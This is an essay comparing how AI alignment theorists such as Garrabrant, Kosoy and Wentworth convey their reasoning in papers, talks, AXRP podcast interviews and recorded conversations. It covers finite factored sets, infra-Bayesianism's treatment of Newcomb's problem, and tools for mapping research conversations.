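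In the first video, Wentworth argues that something like a computer program is a natural way to represent a world with locality and symmetry. One viewer commented that they didn't follow, because every beginner has seen distant parts of a program interfere with each other. Wentworth's two-paragraph written reply supplied what the viewer had missed, the distinction between what a computation does and how it does it. In a hash function, which scrambles its input, every input bit affects every output bit, but the function consists of simple, repeated steps that each involve only a few bits. For a world without locality or symmetry, he imagines a grid in which each point depends on the entire past of every other point, by a different rule each time. He guesses that minds couldn't exist there.

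Wentworth doesn't think a lecture is the best form of this exercise either. The exercise began at a retreat in January, when a participant named Eliana asked how minds could have evolved from scratch and six people spent three hours working through the answer. He called it the highlight of the retreat. He writes that the most fun version is a stream of questions from someone who is curious and "digs in whenever hands are waved". Tyre did a decent job of this, but Wentworth was also steering him to get through the topics. Wentworth is describing what he enjoys, not what viewers learn, but someone who stops a speaker at every vague step should still get more of the missing reasons on record. Garrabrant's talk is a chance to check that.

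### Three versions of finite factored sets

Garrabrant gave his talk at least twice in 2021. The edited transcript of one version, *Finite Factored Sets*, includes a few questions. The transcript of the other, a talk to LessWrong users on 23 May that is also called *Finite Factored Sets*, includes many more spoken questions and the audience's text chat, though its editor cut passages where Garrabrant only read out a slide. Readers can compare both with the formal paper, which gives more reasons than one might expect.

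| | Formal paper | First transcript | Transcript with chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why not take the variables as given? | Yes, with the example of a doctor's misdiagnosis | Yes | Yes |
| AI risk as the motive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Game of Life example | No | Yes | Yes |
| Why conditional history has a second condition | In abstract terms | Only that the definition fails without it | With a two-bit example |
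| Ways to define orthogonality for infinite sets | Three | None | One |
| Comparison of history with entropy | No | No | Yes |
| Origin in Cartesian frames | Only the mathematical connection | Only a mention | Yes |

The reason for the second condition, for example, is hard to put into words. The conditional history of a question is the smallest set of factors that settles it, given that some fact is already known. The second condition requires that one can check the known fact by looking separately at the factors inside and outside the history. In the first transcript, Garrabrant declines to give an intuition for this condition. He says that conditional orthogonality, which he builds on this definition, feels natural to him after working with it for a while, but that he has no good way to convey that.

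In the other talk, Garrabrant found an example. Suppose you and I each have a bit, and we know that they match. Either bit alone is enough to determine mine, but the set containing only my bit and the set containing only yours have no factors in common, so there is no single smallest set. The extra condition solves the problem because nobody can check that the bits match by looking at each one separately, so the history has to include both. Garrabrant makes the same point in the paper, where he explains that learning a fact can entangle factors that were independent before, but the example makes it much easier to see.

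The comparison with entropy seems to explain where part of the mathematics came from. Garrabrant told the audience that some of his lemmas look like theorems about entropy with the sums and averages replaced by unions. One lemma in the paper fits this description exactly. In it, the history of two questions together is the union of the history of the first and the histories of the second given each possible answer to the first. In the matching theorem, the entropy of two variables together is the entropy of the first plus the average entropy of the second given each value of the first. Garrabrant proves the lemma in the paper without mentioning the resemblance, which he brought up in the talk as an extra after finishing the last slide.

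### Questions that drew out reasons

Garrabrant recommends factored sets partly because they work well with variables that are functions of other variables. This confused Kosoy, who was in the audience. She said that if everything is deterministic, there is only one possible outcome and no probability distribution to learn from. Garrabrant replied that he meant only that some variables determine others. He then went on what he called a long tangent to explain that he doesn't think a variable has any reality beyond the information it contains.

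Suppose X′ is an exact copy of X. In Pearl's framework one can draw an arrow from X to X′ and another from X to Y, so that X comes before Y and X′ does not. One can also swap X and X′ and reverse that result, even though they always have the same value. In a factored set they are the same partition, so they have the same history and this ambiguity can't arise. Garrabrant writes in the paper that his framework has determinism built in. The answer to Kosoy gives the philosophical view behind that choice.

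Readers pressed Garrabrant further on this in the comments below the first transcript. One, cousin_it, imagined that Alice looks into three envelopes and Bob looks into ten, including Alice's three. By Garrabrant's definition, Alice's knowledge comes strictly before Bob's, though she has told him nothing. Garrabrant partly agreed, and said this was one reason he talks about time and not causality. In both talks he had said he would use the two words interchangeably, so a viewer who didn't read the comments would miss a distinction he cares about.

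Daniel Filan asked about a chain of three yes-or-no variables in which R influences S and S influences T, and assumed that these variables would be the three factors. Garrabrant said that this was the wrong translation, because factors have to be independent and these variables aren't. The first factor should be the value of R, which has two possibilities. The second should be the rule that turns R into S, which has four, since each value of R can lead to either value of S. The third should be the rule that turns S into T, which also has four. That makes 32 combinations of factor values, but observers see only the eight combinations of R, S and T. Filan then suggested that the factors are like the things that were true at the origin of time, and Garrabrant agreed.

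The paper warns in a footnote that "factorize" has two meanings here, and its definition of a model allows this kind of hidden structure. But it includes neither the worked translation nor Filan's summary, which may be the most helpful sentence in the discussion for someone who already knows Pearl's theory. The exchange was useful because Filan knew the subject well enough to voice a specific misunderstanding.

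In the other talk, Garrabrant used Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to the state of their neighbours. He said the history of "is this cell alive at step five?" is the square of starting cells within five steps of it. David Spivak asked what intuition let him say this without an enormous calculation. Garrabrant said he asks himself what he would need to know to compute the value, and that he had also built small gadgets in the game to make sure every cell in the square could make a difference. Spivak replied that he still didn't see how to get the intuition from the definition, and Garrabrant moved on because he had more to cover. The slides, *Finite Factored Sets*, give only the resulting formula.

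Kosoy asked in the chat whether a set of independence rules could fit a probability distribution and yet fit no factored set. Nobody replied there, but a later remark by Garrabrant implies that the answer is yes. If the numbers 0 to 3 are equally likely, "small or large?" is independent of "even or odd?" and also of "inner or outer?". But it isn't independent of those two combined, because together they determine the number. In a factored set, a question that is orthogonal to two others must be orthogonal to their combination, so no factored set fits even this simple case. In the paper, Garrabrant describes this as a major obstacle to one of the applications he hoped for.

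### What lecturers leave out unless someone asks

When the three lecturers follow their own plans, they mainly add order, motivation and emphasis. The added emphasis is easy to overlook. Garrabrant's paper and most of his talk present factored sets as a new way to infer temporal order. Near the end of the talk, he explained that he had focused on this because it was concrete, and that many of the applications he was excited about involved modelling agents. He also told the LessWrong audience that he hadn't spent much time on temporal inference. Someone who had read only the paper could easily think temporal inference was the main goal.

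Garrabrant explained how he got to the idea only because Ben Pace asked when he had done the work. He said he had started after finishing Cartesian frames, an earlier framework of his in which a function determines the world from an agent's choice and the state of its environment. He was frustrated that the framework took this function as given, and wanted to derive it from something more basic. He also wondered what it meant for the agent and environment to be independent. These questions led him to factored sets. In the paper he explains how the two frameworks are related and says that the older one mostly fails to capture time, but he doesn't mention that his frustration with it led to the new one. Even in his answer to Pace, he didn't say how long the work took or which definitions he tried first.

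Garrabrant also expressed doubt about the whole project when answering a question. The opening slide goes from reducing existential risk to "weird math/philosophy" in five lines. When someone asked how the work would lead to safer systems, he began with "Man, I don't know" and said he was trying to figure out what agency is. He then suggested that it might help through a better theory of agents that are part of their environment and through a successor to Pearl's methods. The successor might make it easier to understand what an AI system is doing.

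The paper is often the better source on technical doubts. In it, Garrabrant describes three ways to define orthogonality for infinite sets and favours the third because he thinks only that one can keep the properties he wants. In the talk he mentions only the third. But he also guesses in the talk that a computer could always decide whether one thing must come before another, which he describes in the paper only as an open question.

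The reason a speaker gives in a talk may also depend on who is listening. In the first transcript, Garrabrant says that he is presenting combinatorics because he trained as a combinatorialist, and that if he were better he would probably use category theory. When someone in the LessWrong audience raised a more abstract approach, he said he had chosen combinatorics so that people would need less background. Both reasons could be true, but someone who watched only one of the videos would hear only one of them.

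Some reasons never reached the recording. Wentworth wrote in the chat that a factored set is easier to picture as a set with coordinates, and that he had asked Garrabrant why he used the more complicated definition. Wentworth reported that Garrabrant had "some good reasons" but didn't say what they were. Later readers can ask in the comments, and the first transcript has 97 of them. Kosoy's profile shows no comments on her 24 lectures, so the only public questions and answers her viewers have are those from her scholars in the room.

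## Podcast interviews compared with the posts they discuss

Several of the best explanations in Garrabrant's talks came in response to unplanned audience questions. A podcast interview is almost entirely questions and answers, and the interviewer can prepare. But Kosoy, Garrabrant and Wentworth had all explained their work in informal posts or talks before they went on AXRP, so to be useful, the interviews have to add something to those as well as to the formal papers.

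### How AXRP works

AXRP stands for AI X-risk Research Podcast, and "x-risk" is short for existential risk. Filan, then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), launched it in December 2020, according to CHAI's *Daniel Filan Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2021). In *Announcing AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2020), he said he would interview researchers about a paper, its ideas and why they matter. On the podcast's website, he adds that he hopes to get a sense of why the researcher wrote the paper.

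Filan reads the work before he records an interview. He also attended Garrabrant's talk to LessWrong users in May 2021, and in the transcript, *Finite Factored Sets*, he asks in the chat whether the framework has any pictures. The next message is about something else. He asked again in his interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), which came out about a month later, and got an answer. Pearl's diagrams are easy to draw because Pearl starts with a few variables. Ten yes-or-no variables describe 1,024 possible worlds, and Garrabrant counts every partition of those worlds as a variable, which is far too many to draw.

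Filan asks guests to define terms he already knows, then restates their answers in his own words. Sometimes the guest's correction is the useful part. He suggested to Kosoy that infra-Bayesianism was meant both to cope with environments the agent can't fully imagine and to make good decisions when something predicts the agent. Kosoy replied that the second was a special case of the first. If something can predict the agent, the agent can't also predict it without a paradox, so the agent's hypotheses can't describe it exactly.

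He also publishes transcripts, which make it easier to compare an interview with a post. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave him $5,280 towards editing, transcription and recording space. Asya Bergal explained the grant in the fund's *May 2021* (2021), arguing that informal conversations can reveal a researcher's motivations and confidence better than published work can. She had little evidence beyond several episodes she thought were good, some listeners' anecdotes, and 200 to 400 downloads per episode. She also thought conversations had a smaller advantage over blog posts than over papers, and these three guests mostly write blog posts.

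### Kosoy on what a hypothesis can leave out

Filan interviewed Kosoy in March 2021, about six months after the first infra-Bayesianism posts. Kosoy gave the example of a hypothesis that requires the even-numbered bits in a sequence to be 0 and leaves the odd-numbered bits unspecified. Filan asked why an ordinary Bayesian couldn't get the same benefit by averaging over all the distributions that fit the hypothesis.

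Kosoy replied that the average is a single distribution, so it also makes definite predictions about the odd bits. Any distribution that an agent can work with has limited computational complexity. An agent that uses only such distributions is therefore certain that the whole world is simple, which is false, and Kosoy isn't surprised that this causes the agent problems. An infra-Bayesian can treat the even bits as simple and allow the odd ones to be uncomputable. I would expect a reader who already knows Bayesian statistics to raise this objection, and the answer takes only a minute or two.

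Kosoy also said that she hadn't read much about imprecise probability, an existing theory that replaces single probabilities with sets of them, when she had the idea for infra-Bayesianism. She thinks she had probably only heard of the general approach. A reader of LessWrong could easily assume that she started from that literature, because the site describes infra-Bayesianism as building on it. She credits herself and Appel mainly with connecting imprecise probability to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, and with generalizing it.

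### Newcomb's problem with numbers

In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor called Omega offers an agent two boxes. The agent can take the first box or both. The first box contains $1,000,000 if Omega expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. The second box contains $1,000 either way. Agents who take only the first box get $1,000,000, but taking both always seems to add $1,000.

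An infra-Bayesian agent judges each choice by its worst case. In Newcomb's problem, if nothing rules out a wrong prediction, taking one box could yield $0 and taking both guarantees $1,000, so the agent takes both. Kosoy and Appel fix this with the Nirvana trick, which here counts a wrong prediction as infinitely good.

| Choice | Omega expected one box | Omega expected both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
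| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Infinitely good, instead of $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Infinitely good, instead of $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Wrong predictions now carry an infinite reward, so they can no longer be the worst case. The agent therefore compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box. Kosoy explains that she can't just tell the agent that Omega will be right, because hypotheses in reinforcement learning describe which observations follow which actions, and "it will predict what I do" isn't a legitimate hypothesis of that form. The infinite reward never conflicts with the agent's experience, because a good predictor never gives the agent a chance to collect it.

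Kosoy told Filan that she had introduced this device as "a kind of ad hoc thing". Later she and Appel noticed that they could allow an empty set of distributions, which represents an impossible event. The minimum over an empty set counts as infinity, so the infinite reward follows from treating a wrong prediction as impossible. The comment below the 2020 introduction also records much the same change of mind. A December 2025 post by Gelb on Newcombian problems, listed on LessWrong, gives a formal treatment.

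Filan then raised a harder version from the original posts, in which the agent can see whether the million is in the box. Omega fills the box only if it expects the agent to take only that box when it is full. If Omega wrongly expects the agent to take both, it leaves the box empty, and the agent never gets the chance to prove the prediction wrong, so the infinite reward doesn't help.

Adding some noise solves this. If there is a 1% chance that the box is full whatever Omega expects, an agent that plans to take one box has a 1% chance of exposing the wrong prediction, and 1% of infinity is still infinity. Kosoy proposed creating the noise by making the agent occasionally do something it didn't intend. Filan needed two more rounds of questions to see why this worked. Kosoy then said that the solution seemed "a little hacky" and that she couldn't see a deep philosophical justification for it,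 though there might be one. The posts already contained the problem, but her judgement of the solution is the kind of thing Bergal hoped informal conversation would bring out.

Filan asked Kosoy what people should do about their past if they convert to infra-Bayesianism in middle age. Kosoy hadn't thought about this before, but worked out that they should choose the policy that would have looked best from birth, given what they had actually done since. The update rule already does this, because how an agent updates on an event depends on what it did before and what it would have done if the event hadn't happened. The coin example in the posts works the same way, since an agent that sees heads still counts what it would have received if the coin had landed tails. The question also made Kosoy realize that she hadn't thought much about how her theory applies to human reasoning.

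### Why Garrabrant chose combinatorics

Filan complained to Garrabrant that much of finite factored sets could be category theory, which describes mathematical objects by the maps between them. Garrabrant had answered this briefly in *Finite Factored Sets* and the LessWrong talk, referring to his own training and his audience's background.

Garrabrant gives a fuller answer in the interview. He had worked out much of the category theory, but he trusted his taste in it less and kept changing things, which stopped him from finishing. He also thought prerequisites were especially harmful for this work. Someone who knows what a set is can follow nearly all of the proofs, so requiring category theory would shut out people who could otherwise read it.

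His other reason was an integer sequence. The numbers of factorizations of sets with one element, two elements, three and so on form a sequence that he couldn't find in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which has over 300,000 entries. In both talks he mentions this as a surprise. He told Filan that he isn't particularly scholarly and finds it hard to tell what people have already done, so the missing sequence seemed like an objective test. It also made a good opening pitch, which was a reason to keep the combinatorics. I think it is weaker evidence that the concept was new, because someone could have studied these factorizations without counting them.

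Garrabrant expects the category-theoretic version to be pretty nice. He also described a definition of conditional orthogonality that he thinks leads to that version more naturally. You merge the fewest factors needed to check the known fact one factor at a time, then apply the ordinary definition of orthogonality. In his example of two bits that are known to match, the bits must merge into one factor, so both questions depend on it and aren't orthogonal.

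### Where factored sets came from

Garrabrant had told Ben Pace in May about his frustration with Cartesian frames, and he told Filan more about the mathematics behind it. A function is a relation plus the condition that each input has exactly one output. Garrabrant noticed that the input to the function in Cartesian frames was a product of an agent's choice and its environment, so one could change the choice and leave the environment alone. He wanted to describe that structure as a set of extra conditions too, and working them out led him to orthogonality.

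Elsewhere in the interview he mentions an intermediate stage, when he was working with pairs of questions for which every combination of answers is possible. On the set {0, 1, 2, 3}, "small or large?" and "inner or outer?" meet this condition. But if the factors are "small or large?" and "even or odd?", the histories of the first two questions overlap, so they aren't orthogonal. The final definition also requires that the answer to one question can change without changing the answer to the other. Someone who reads only the final definition has no reason to suspect that there was a weaker one.

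Garrabrant's longer-term motivation was a problem with causal loops. An agent's forecast affects its choice, and its choice affects what happens. If the forecast also depends on what happens, the causal arrows form a circle, which Pearl's framework doesn't allow. Garrabrant had spent at least three years trying to fix this. He became more hopeful when he realized that many of these loops come from confusing a variable with a simplified copy of it. In his framework, the simplified copy is never later than the detailed variable, so a rough forecast can come before the event.

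Filan tested this on Newcomb's problem by asking what extra detail the actual choice contains if Omega's prediction is perfect. Garrabrant conceded that the prediction and the choice are then more like a single variable. Different levels of detail are needed when the agent can also partly simulate Omega and so sees predictions of its own behaviour. An agent can't contain a complete simulation of itself, so those predictions have to leave something out.

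### The case Garrabrant makes and the reason he works

When Filan asked how this work reduces the risk from AI, Garrabrant said he had opinions in both directions. He sometimes thought the work wouldn't be useful and he should do something else. The strongest case he could make for it was that factored sets might help identify good concepts, including those inside an AI system.

Garrabrant's example uses an object that is numbered 0 or 1 and coloured blue or green. The object is "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. If number and colour are independent and 70% of objects are green, then 70% of the 0s are grue but only 30% of the 1s are, so grueness is correlated with number. We can therefore infer from the statistics that colour is the more basic concept. But if exactly half the objects were green, grueness would also be independent of number, and we couldn't use this test to distinguish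 colour from grueness. He acknowledges that his framework, like Pearl's, doesn't handle such coincidences.

Filan objected that finding good concepts is different from finding the concepts a system is actually using. Garrabrant suggested that individual neurons in a network might be like grueness, a confusing mixture of simpler properties. But then he said that this wasn't his main motivation. He had been trying to understand agents and happened to find something that might be useful for identifying concepts. He counts accidental discoveries like that as a reason for working so abstractly. Someone who heard only the grue argument would probably misunderstand why he does this research.

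### How Garrabrant works

The episode's "How Scott researches" section lasts about 18 minutes, going by the timestamps on AXRP's episode page (2021). It contains more heuristics than any of the talks and lectures discussed above.

- He writes in order to think. He often types up mathematics in an online editor and has new thoughts as a result, or talks to people about formalisms and odd philosophy.
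- Once a tool is good enough, he fixes the details so that he can build on it without thinking about them. He doesn't consider that stage the interesting part of research.
- When something important is full of mistakes or inconsistencies, he asks what it is built out of. He goes down one step and doesn't try to reach the atoms.
- If a model is wrong but keeps producing good ideas, he keeps using it. If correcting it stops the ideas, he undoes the correction. He once wrote a post about what the colour wheel from the card game Magic: The Gathering implies for AI safety.
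- He lets each model cover only some topics. He links this to logical induction, an earlier theory of his about uncertainty in mathematics, which combines opinions that don't each have to answer every question.
- He imagines what particular people would say. He doesn't much mind if the real person would disagree, because he wants ideas from them and isn't trying to predict them.
- He had spent the past year thinking mostly alone. Earlier, he says, he had made the mistake of averaging his views with those of the people around him. He thought isolation had been good for that year and might not always be.

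The rule about going down a step has the best support, because the rest of the interview shows Garrabrant following it. He did this with the function and the product in Cartesian frames. He also contrasted himself with Abram Demski, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who builds on logical induction. Garrabrant objects that the theory relies on an unexplained notion of time, so he wants to go back and work out what time is.

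The rule about wrong models is harder to follow, because Garrabrant doesn't say how to tell when a fruitful model has started to mislead you, and a newcomer is probably worse at noticing this than he is. We also know about most of these habits only from his own description, and experts can be wrong about their own methods.

When Filan asked near the end of this part whether he should have asked anything else, Garrabrant said that he didn't expect to use probability much, although he talks about it a lot in the published work. He also admitted that he pictures one of his own examples as one of Pearl's diagrams, which he called "a bad sign", though not a strong one because the framework was so new.

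### Wentworth's bacteria and markets

Filan starts his 2022 interview with Wentworth by asking what we don't understand about agency. Wentworth's first example is the bacterium E. coli, which can find a grain of sugar in water. Its readings of the sugar level are very noisy, so it has to track them over time. A sensor on its surface returns to a baseline when the level stays constant, which lets the cell tell whether the sugar is increasing or decreasing. The cell keeps swimming as long as the sugar is increasing, and otherwise stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction.

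Biologists say that a cell gathers information and makes decisions, but their models are just equations for changing chemical quantities. Wentworth wants a way to get from such equations to the cell's goals and its model of the world. He sees the same difficulty with neural networks, which are too big for a person to understand by looking at the numbers.

His other example is a financial market. Some well-known theorems seem to imply that if nobody can extract free money from a system, it behaves as if it were maximizing an expected utility. An ideal market fits that description, so Wentworth looked for its utility function and found that it generally doesn't have one. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 shares of Apple and 100 of Google, and later hold 150 of each. The rate at which they will now swap the two stocks can depend on which trades got them there. The theorems assume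 that preferences don't depend on history.

Filan asked for two such paths. Wentworth said he couldn't give a numerical example off the top of his head, but he explained that trades change who is rich. An example is easy to work out on paper. Suppose one trader always keeps three quarters of their wealth in Apple and the rest in Google, another does the opposite, and together they own the 150 shares of each. If they are equally rich, half of the total wealth is in each stock, so the shares trade one for one. If the Apple enthusiast has five sixths of the wealth, two thirds of the total is in Apple, so one Apple share is worth two Google shares.

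*Natural Latents* states conditions that a variable has to meet. The examples of the bacterium and the market show why anyone would want those conditions. The market example also shows how Wentworth uses real systems. Filan had suggested that advanced AI might be more like an ideal agent than like E. coli. Wentworth agreed that ideal agents matter as a limit that real ones approach, but said that people have to get their ideas about the ideal from somewhere. When a real system seems agent-like but violates a theorem about ideal agents, he takes that as a strong hint to change the theorem.

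Wentworth gets from agents to abstraction through boundaries. Physics contains no basic line between an agent and its surroundings, so he treats that line as an abstraction. Filan objected that physicists defined force and pressure without a general theory of abstraction, so perhaps we could do the same for agency. Wentworth conceded that this was possible, but he expects a theory of abstraction to be faster, because nobody seemed to be finding the definitions quickly and Claude Shannon needed about ten years to work out information theory. His research programme is therefore partly a bet that this route is faster, which is a more modest claim than saying that we can't understand agents without abstractions.

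In another useful exchange, Wentworth read Filan's notes and objected to a question that assumed human values assign a number to each possible world. He replied that values apply to things in people's models of the world, such as trees and windows, and that people had values long before they knew about quantum fields. If different minds share the same abstractions, that is a reason to expect some things in those models to match things in the world. This connects the natural abstraction hypothesis to the problem of teaching human values to an AI.

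### Slips in speech and in the transcripts

In the middle of her best explanation, Kosoy introduced the hypothesis that all the even bits are 0, but then mistakenly described its convex set as the distributions in which the odd bits are 0. Filan went back to even bits without pointing out the mistake, and Kosoy later stated the example correctly. A reader who understands the idea can easily correct the error, but someone new to convex sets might waste time looking for a reason for the switch.

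The transcripts include corrections for some errors but not for similar ones nearby. Kosoy noticed that she had said "realizable" when she meant "rationalizable", a term from game theory for strategies that a player could reasonably choose. The transcript has the right word in brackets, but later in the same sentence it has "non-realizable strategies", which is presumably the same slip. This is confusing because nonrealizability is the problem the theory addresses. In Wentworth's interview, a bracketed note corrects his figure of 30,000 genes for E. coli to about 4,400, but there is no correction when he says 15,000 to 20,000 a few minutes later.

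Other errors probably come from transcription. In the transcript, Garrabrant recommends restricting which "petitions" one can take, but he must have said "partitions". Kosoy's remark about how little she knew of imprecise probability includes the phrase "vaguely sober", which makes no sense there. This error is more serious because it is in the sentence about where her idea came from.

Garrabrant's mistake about myopia is more interesting, because he gave a wrong reason and then noticed. He chose Evan Hubinger's work on myopic AI systems, which don't plan far ahead, as an example of a practical question that had led him back to his abstract ones. He said that thinking about these systems had made him want a better notion of time. Filan suggested using ordinary physical time and building a system that cares only about the next ten seconds. Garrabrant answered that we can't look at a system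 and tell whether it is doing that. He then said that his example had been "a little off", and that the thought he was remembering had been about counterfactuals and about where an agent ends and its environment begins. He still felt that the example worked.

An author who noticed this in a draft would probably have changed the example without readers knowing. The transcript shows how easily a theorist can give a plausible motive that wasn't the real one. It also shows why follow-up questions matter, since he corrected himself only after Filan proposed a simple answer.

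### Tidy stories and questions nobody asked

After a couple of false starts, Garrabrant introduced his account of Cartesian frames as "a story that I can kind of tell". It agrees with what he told Pace a month earlier, but this is weak confirmation because he may have been repeating a story he had already settled on. The history looks less tidy in the rest of the interview, where he says he had worried about loops for years and had tried a weaker notion than orthogonality. The story includes neither. He also says that much of the interesting work happened in late 2020.

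Filan never asked which definitions had failed. He also didn't ask why Garrabrant prefers partitions to coordinates, so the interview, too, lacks the "good reasons" that Wentworth mentioned in May. He didn't ask Kosoy why an agent should judge a hypothesis by its worst case, although her solution to Newcomb's problem depends on this rule. She volunteered that her idea came before most of her reading, but he didn't ask what had prompted it.

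Filan also left some answers unchallenged. Wentworth argued that a person has far too few atoms to hold complete information about the rest of the universe, unless the rest has some extremely simple structure. Filan asked whether the universe hadn't started in a low-entropy state, which might be easy to describe. Wentworth said "Not that I know of" and Filan moved on. The question deserved a better answer, because a low-entropy beginning is a standard idea in physics and bears directly on the exception Wentworth had just made.

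Some knowledge might not come out in an interview, however good the questions are. Wentworth told Filan that his kind of research depends on skills he can't explain very well, but that people can pick them up by working closely with someone who has them. He had recently been doing mathematics with an apprentice and asked him to sketch the mental picture behind what he had just written, but the apprentice didn't have one. Wentworth considers it crucial to picture a typical example while doing mathematics, so he set some exercises, and he says the apprentice had improved noticeably within a week or two. Wentworth could describe the skill to Filan in a few sentences, but he learned that his apprentice lacked it by watching him work.

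## Recorded working sessions

Wentworth found out what his apprentice was missing by watching him work. A recording of a theorist at work might similarly show outsiders which approach the theorist tries first, how long they pursue a dead end, what makes them change a definition and how they react to a counterexample. In a lecture or interview, the theorist can describe these things only from memory.

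Garrabrant's definition of conditional history is an example of what is missing. Its second condition deals with cases like the two matching bits, where there would otherwise be no single smallest set. A theorist could instead have handled that case by picking one of the bits by convention, leaving the history undefined, or merging the bits, as Garrabrant did in the alternative he described to Filan. But he didn't say whether he had started without the condition, or whether the matching bits led him to add it. He may have thought of them much later, to explain a condition he already had.

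The order matters to a newcomer who wants to learn how to write definitions. If the bits came first, the lesson is to try a definition on tiny cases and see where it fails. If they came later, the lesson might be to decide which theorems you want and add the conditions they need. Garrabrant's memory might not settle the question either, since he gave Filan a plausible but mistaken account of how myopic AI had led him back to abstract work.

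Film records small decisions better than large ones. Garrabrant spent at least three years on the problem of causal loops. A two-hour session could show him abandoning an example after ten minutes, but documenting a dead end that lasted for months would require regular filming or dated notes.

### Demski and Sahil in conversation

Groundless, an alignment research community, has published eight filmed conversations between Abram Demski and Sahil, with transcripts. Demski is the colleague whose approach Garrabrant contrasted with his own. Sahil developed "live theory", which a small group is now trying to turn into software. Each conversation lasts between 1 hour 49 minutes and 2 hours 12 minutes, and together they last nearly 16 hours.

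Live theory starts from the claim that most important concepts depend on context and that no single formula captures them. Groundless illustrates the alternative with a mass email to people invited to a conference. The old method inserts each person's name into a template, while the new one gives a language model instructions for writing every guest a different email. Similarly, an insight about deception could become one piece of mathematics for someone who studies the inside of neural networks and another for someone who tests finished models.

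Going by the site's summaries, which mention no proof attempts or failed definitions, the speakers mostly discuss positions. In one conversation, Demski and Sahil debate whether better interfaces could make AI much more capable very quickly, or lead to self-destructive wireheading, in which a system pursues its reward signal and neglects everything else. In another, they discuss how a weak teacher can train a student who surpasses it. Demski connects this to simulation, while Sahil argues that telling someone about a thing can't always give them a real connection to it.

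That is partly because of the subject. A session can show a definition failing only if the theorist is trying to find the right one, and Groundless doubts that a concept like deception has a right definition. Filming Kosoy or Garrabrant at a whiteboard would be more promising.

The conversations could still show how two theorists deal with a disagreement, and one of their topics also has a written version. In *Questioning Computationalism*, Demski presents Sahil's argument, which begins with someone in bed adjusting the sheet and blanket to regulate their temperature. A perfect computer simulation of that person would keep adjusting its simulated blanket, but its survival would depend on the temperature of the computer. Sahil concludes that the simulated person's efforts to look after themselves no longer concern what keeps them going. An obvious reply is that somebody could tell the simulated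 person that they depend on the computer.

The conversation "Sim-o-phone" seems to take up this reply. Sahil and Demski discuss whether telephoning someone inside a simulation to tell them they are in one would have any effect. Sahil argues that the message is hard to absorb because the person is caught up in the world they already live in, not because they are stupid. According to the summary, Demski "remains unconvinced". The essay gives Demski's explanation of an argument, while the recording shows which parts of a related argument Demski resisted when Sahil made it in person. This is useful evidence about a theorist's doubts, but it doesn't show how either of them builds a theory.

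Sahil's other recordings are closer to lectures. They include a five-and-a-half-hour series of talks at CEEALAR, a residence in England for people working on such problems. Sahil also published part of the live theory sequence as the edited transcript of a talk to one listener, Steve, and kept Steve's occasional questions. Like Wentworth's "Atoms to Agents", the talk is exposition to a listener who can ask questions.

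### A map of a conversation

A recording of even a good working session would be slow to search, which is why Sandia's engineers ignored their own archive. *Live Conversational Threads* (Adiga, 2025) describes a prototype that might help, built by a member of the Groundless group. The software listens to a research conversation and maps it as people talk. Each point on the map is a thread, a fairly independent part of the conversation, with a short summary of what people said. Arrows show how one thread led to another.

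Participants can mark a moment that feels like progress by saying so aloud or using the interface. Someone else can later pick up the marked idea and describe their own research interests, and an AI model then writes a formal version suited to those interests. Adiga shows two outputs: a diagram of causal loops by Claude Sonnet 3.7, and a mathematical proof by DeepSeek Prover v2, from which a second model produced a proof that a computer could check. Adiga expected the quality of the mathematics to improve, and the models in the demonstration are now well over a year old.

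People tried the prototype at two retreats, one in Ooty, India, and one run by PIBBSS, a research fellowship. Adiga thanks them for testing it but doesn't report what they did or whether it helped. In *Groundless Alignment Residency 2025*, Prasad sought $30,000 for a three-to-four-week residency where the developers would turn this and two related prototypes into finished products. The project had raised $15,000, all from one donor.

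For someone studying how a theorist thinks, the map is probably more useful than the generated mathematics. A viewer could use it to go straight to the point where two people dropped one approach and started another. The viewer would still need the recording, because the summaries would leave out the hesitation and wrong turns within a thread. Participants also have to notice at the time that something matters in order to mark it, whereas Sandia had its retirees choose clips years later, when they knew which decisions had turned out well.

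The generated mathematics could even mislead readers. A computer can check that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem expresses what the speaker meant. Adiga mentions a sister project on judging whether a generated formalism is relevant to the situation, but a relevant formalism might still differ from the speaker's. A student who reads an AI's version of a remark by Sahil could learn something true and useful but still misunderstand what Sahil thinks.

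A simple trial would give some people the map and others a plain transcript, and ask both groups to find where and why the speakers changed their minds.

### Twenty livestreams

Programmers and artists already film themselves working, often for hours at a time. In *Streamers Teaching Programming, Art, and Gaming* (2021), Drosos and Guo of the University of California San Diego studied 20 archived livestreams to see what kinds of teaching happen in them. They chose five streams each from web development, data science, digital art and gaming, all by different people. The channels had from 155 to 4.7 million subscribers. The videos range from under 11 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes and total about 23 hours.

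Drosos and Guo asked whether streams could work as a limited form of cognitive apprenticeship, in which a novice watches an expert think aloud while doing a realistic task. They chose only streams that were meant to teach. Two members of the team separately watched every video and read the audience's chat where it was available. They looked for places where the streamer explained something while working, showed how to approach a problem, or reflected on their own thinking. They developed their categories from what they saw and met regularly to resolve disagreements.

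They found four kinds of unplanned teaching. Streamers ran into errors and had to fix them, made up examples on the spot, went off on tangents, and stopped to give general advice.

In a recorded session, one data scientist was analysing results from the Women's World Cup and thought some data was missing, so he wrote a program to collect it from the web. He then found that the data was already in another of his tables, but kept the program as an example of how to collect web data. A polished tutorial would probably have left this out, and viewers would not have seen that an expert can do all that work before checking every table. Later he noticed a score of 13–0 and searched the news to make sure it was real. In an interview, he might not have thought to mention his habit of checking surprising values.

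The advice was also well timed. Another data scientist was doing the tedious work of tracking down missing records and stopped to explain why it was worth doing. Someone who skips this step might not realize that 20 million people are missing from the analysis until they are about to publish a paper. A lecturer could give the same warning, but these viewers had just seen how much patience the work takes.

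Drosos and Guo also noticed that the streamers sometimes failed to explain what they were doing. The World Cup analyst went quickly through several charts without saying why he had picked those from the huge number possible. A gamer told viewers to "just use dashes PROPERLY" to get through a maze, but didn't explain what that meant. An artist's main advice for drawing better eyes was to draw 100 of them. The researchers suggest that experts recognize some patterns without being able to turn them into rules, that some choices depend too much on the situation to explain, and that some actions have become automatic.

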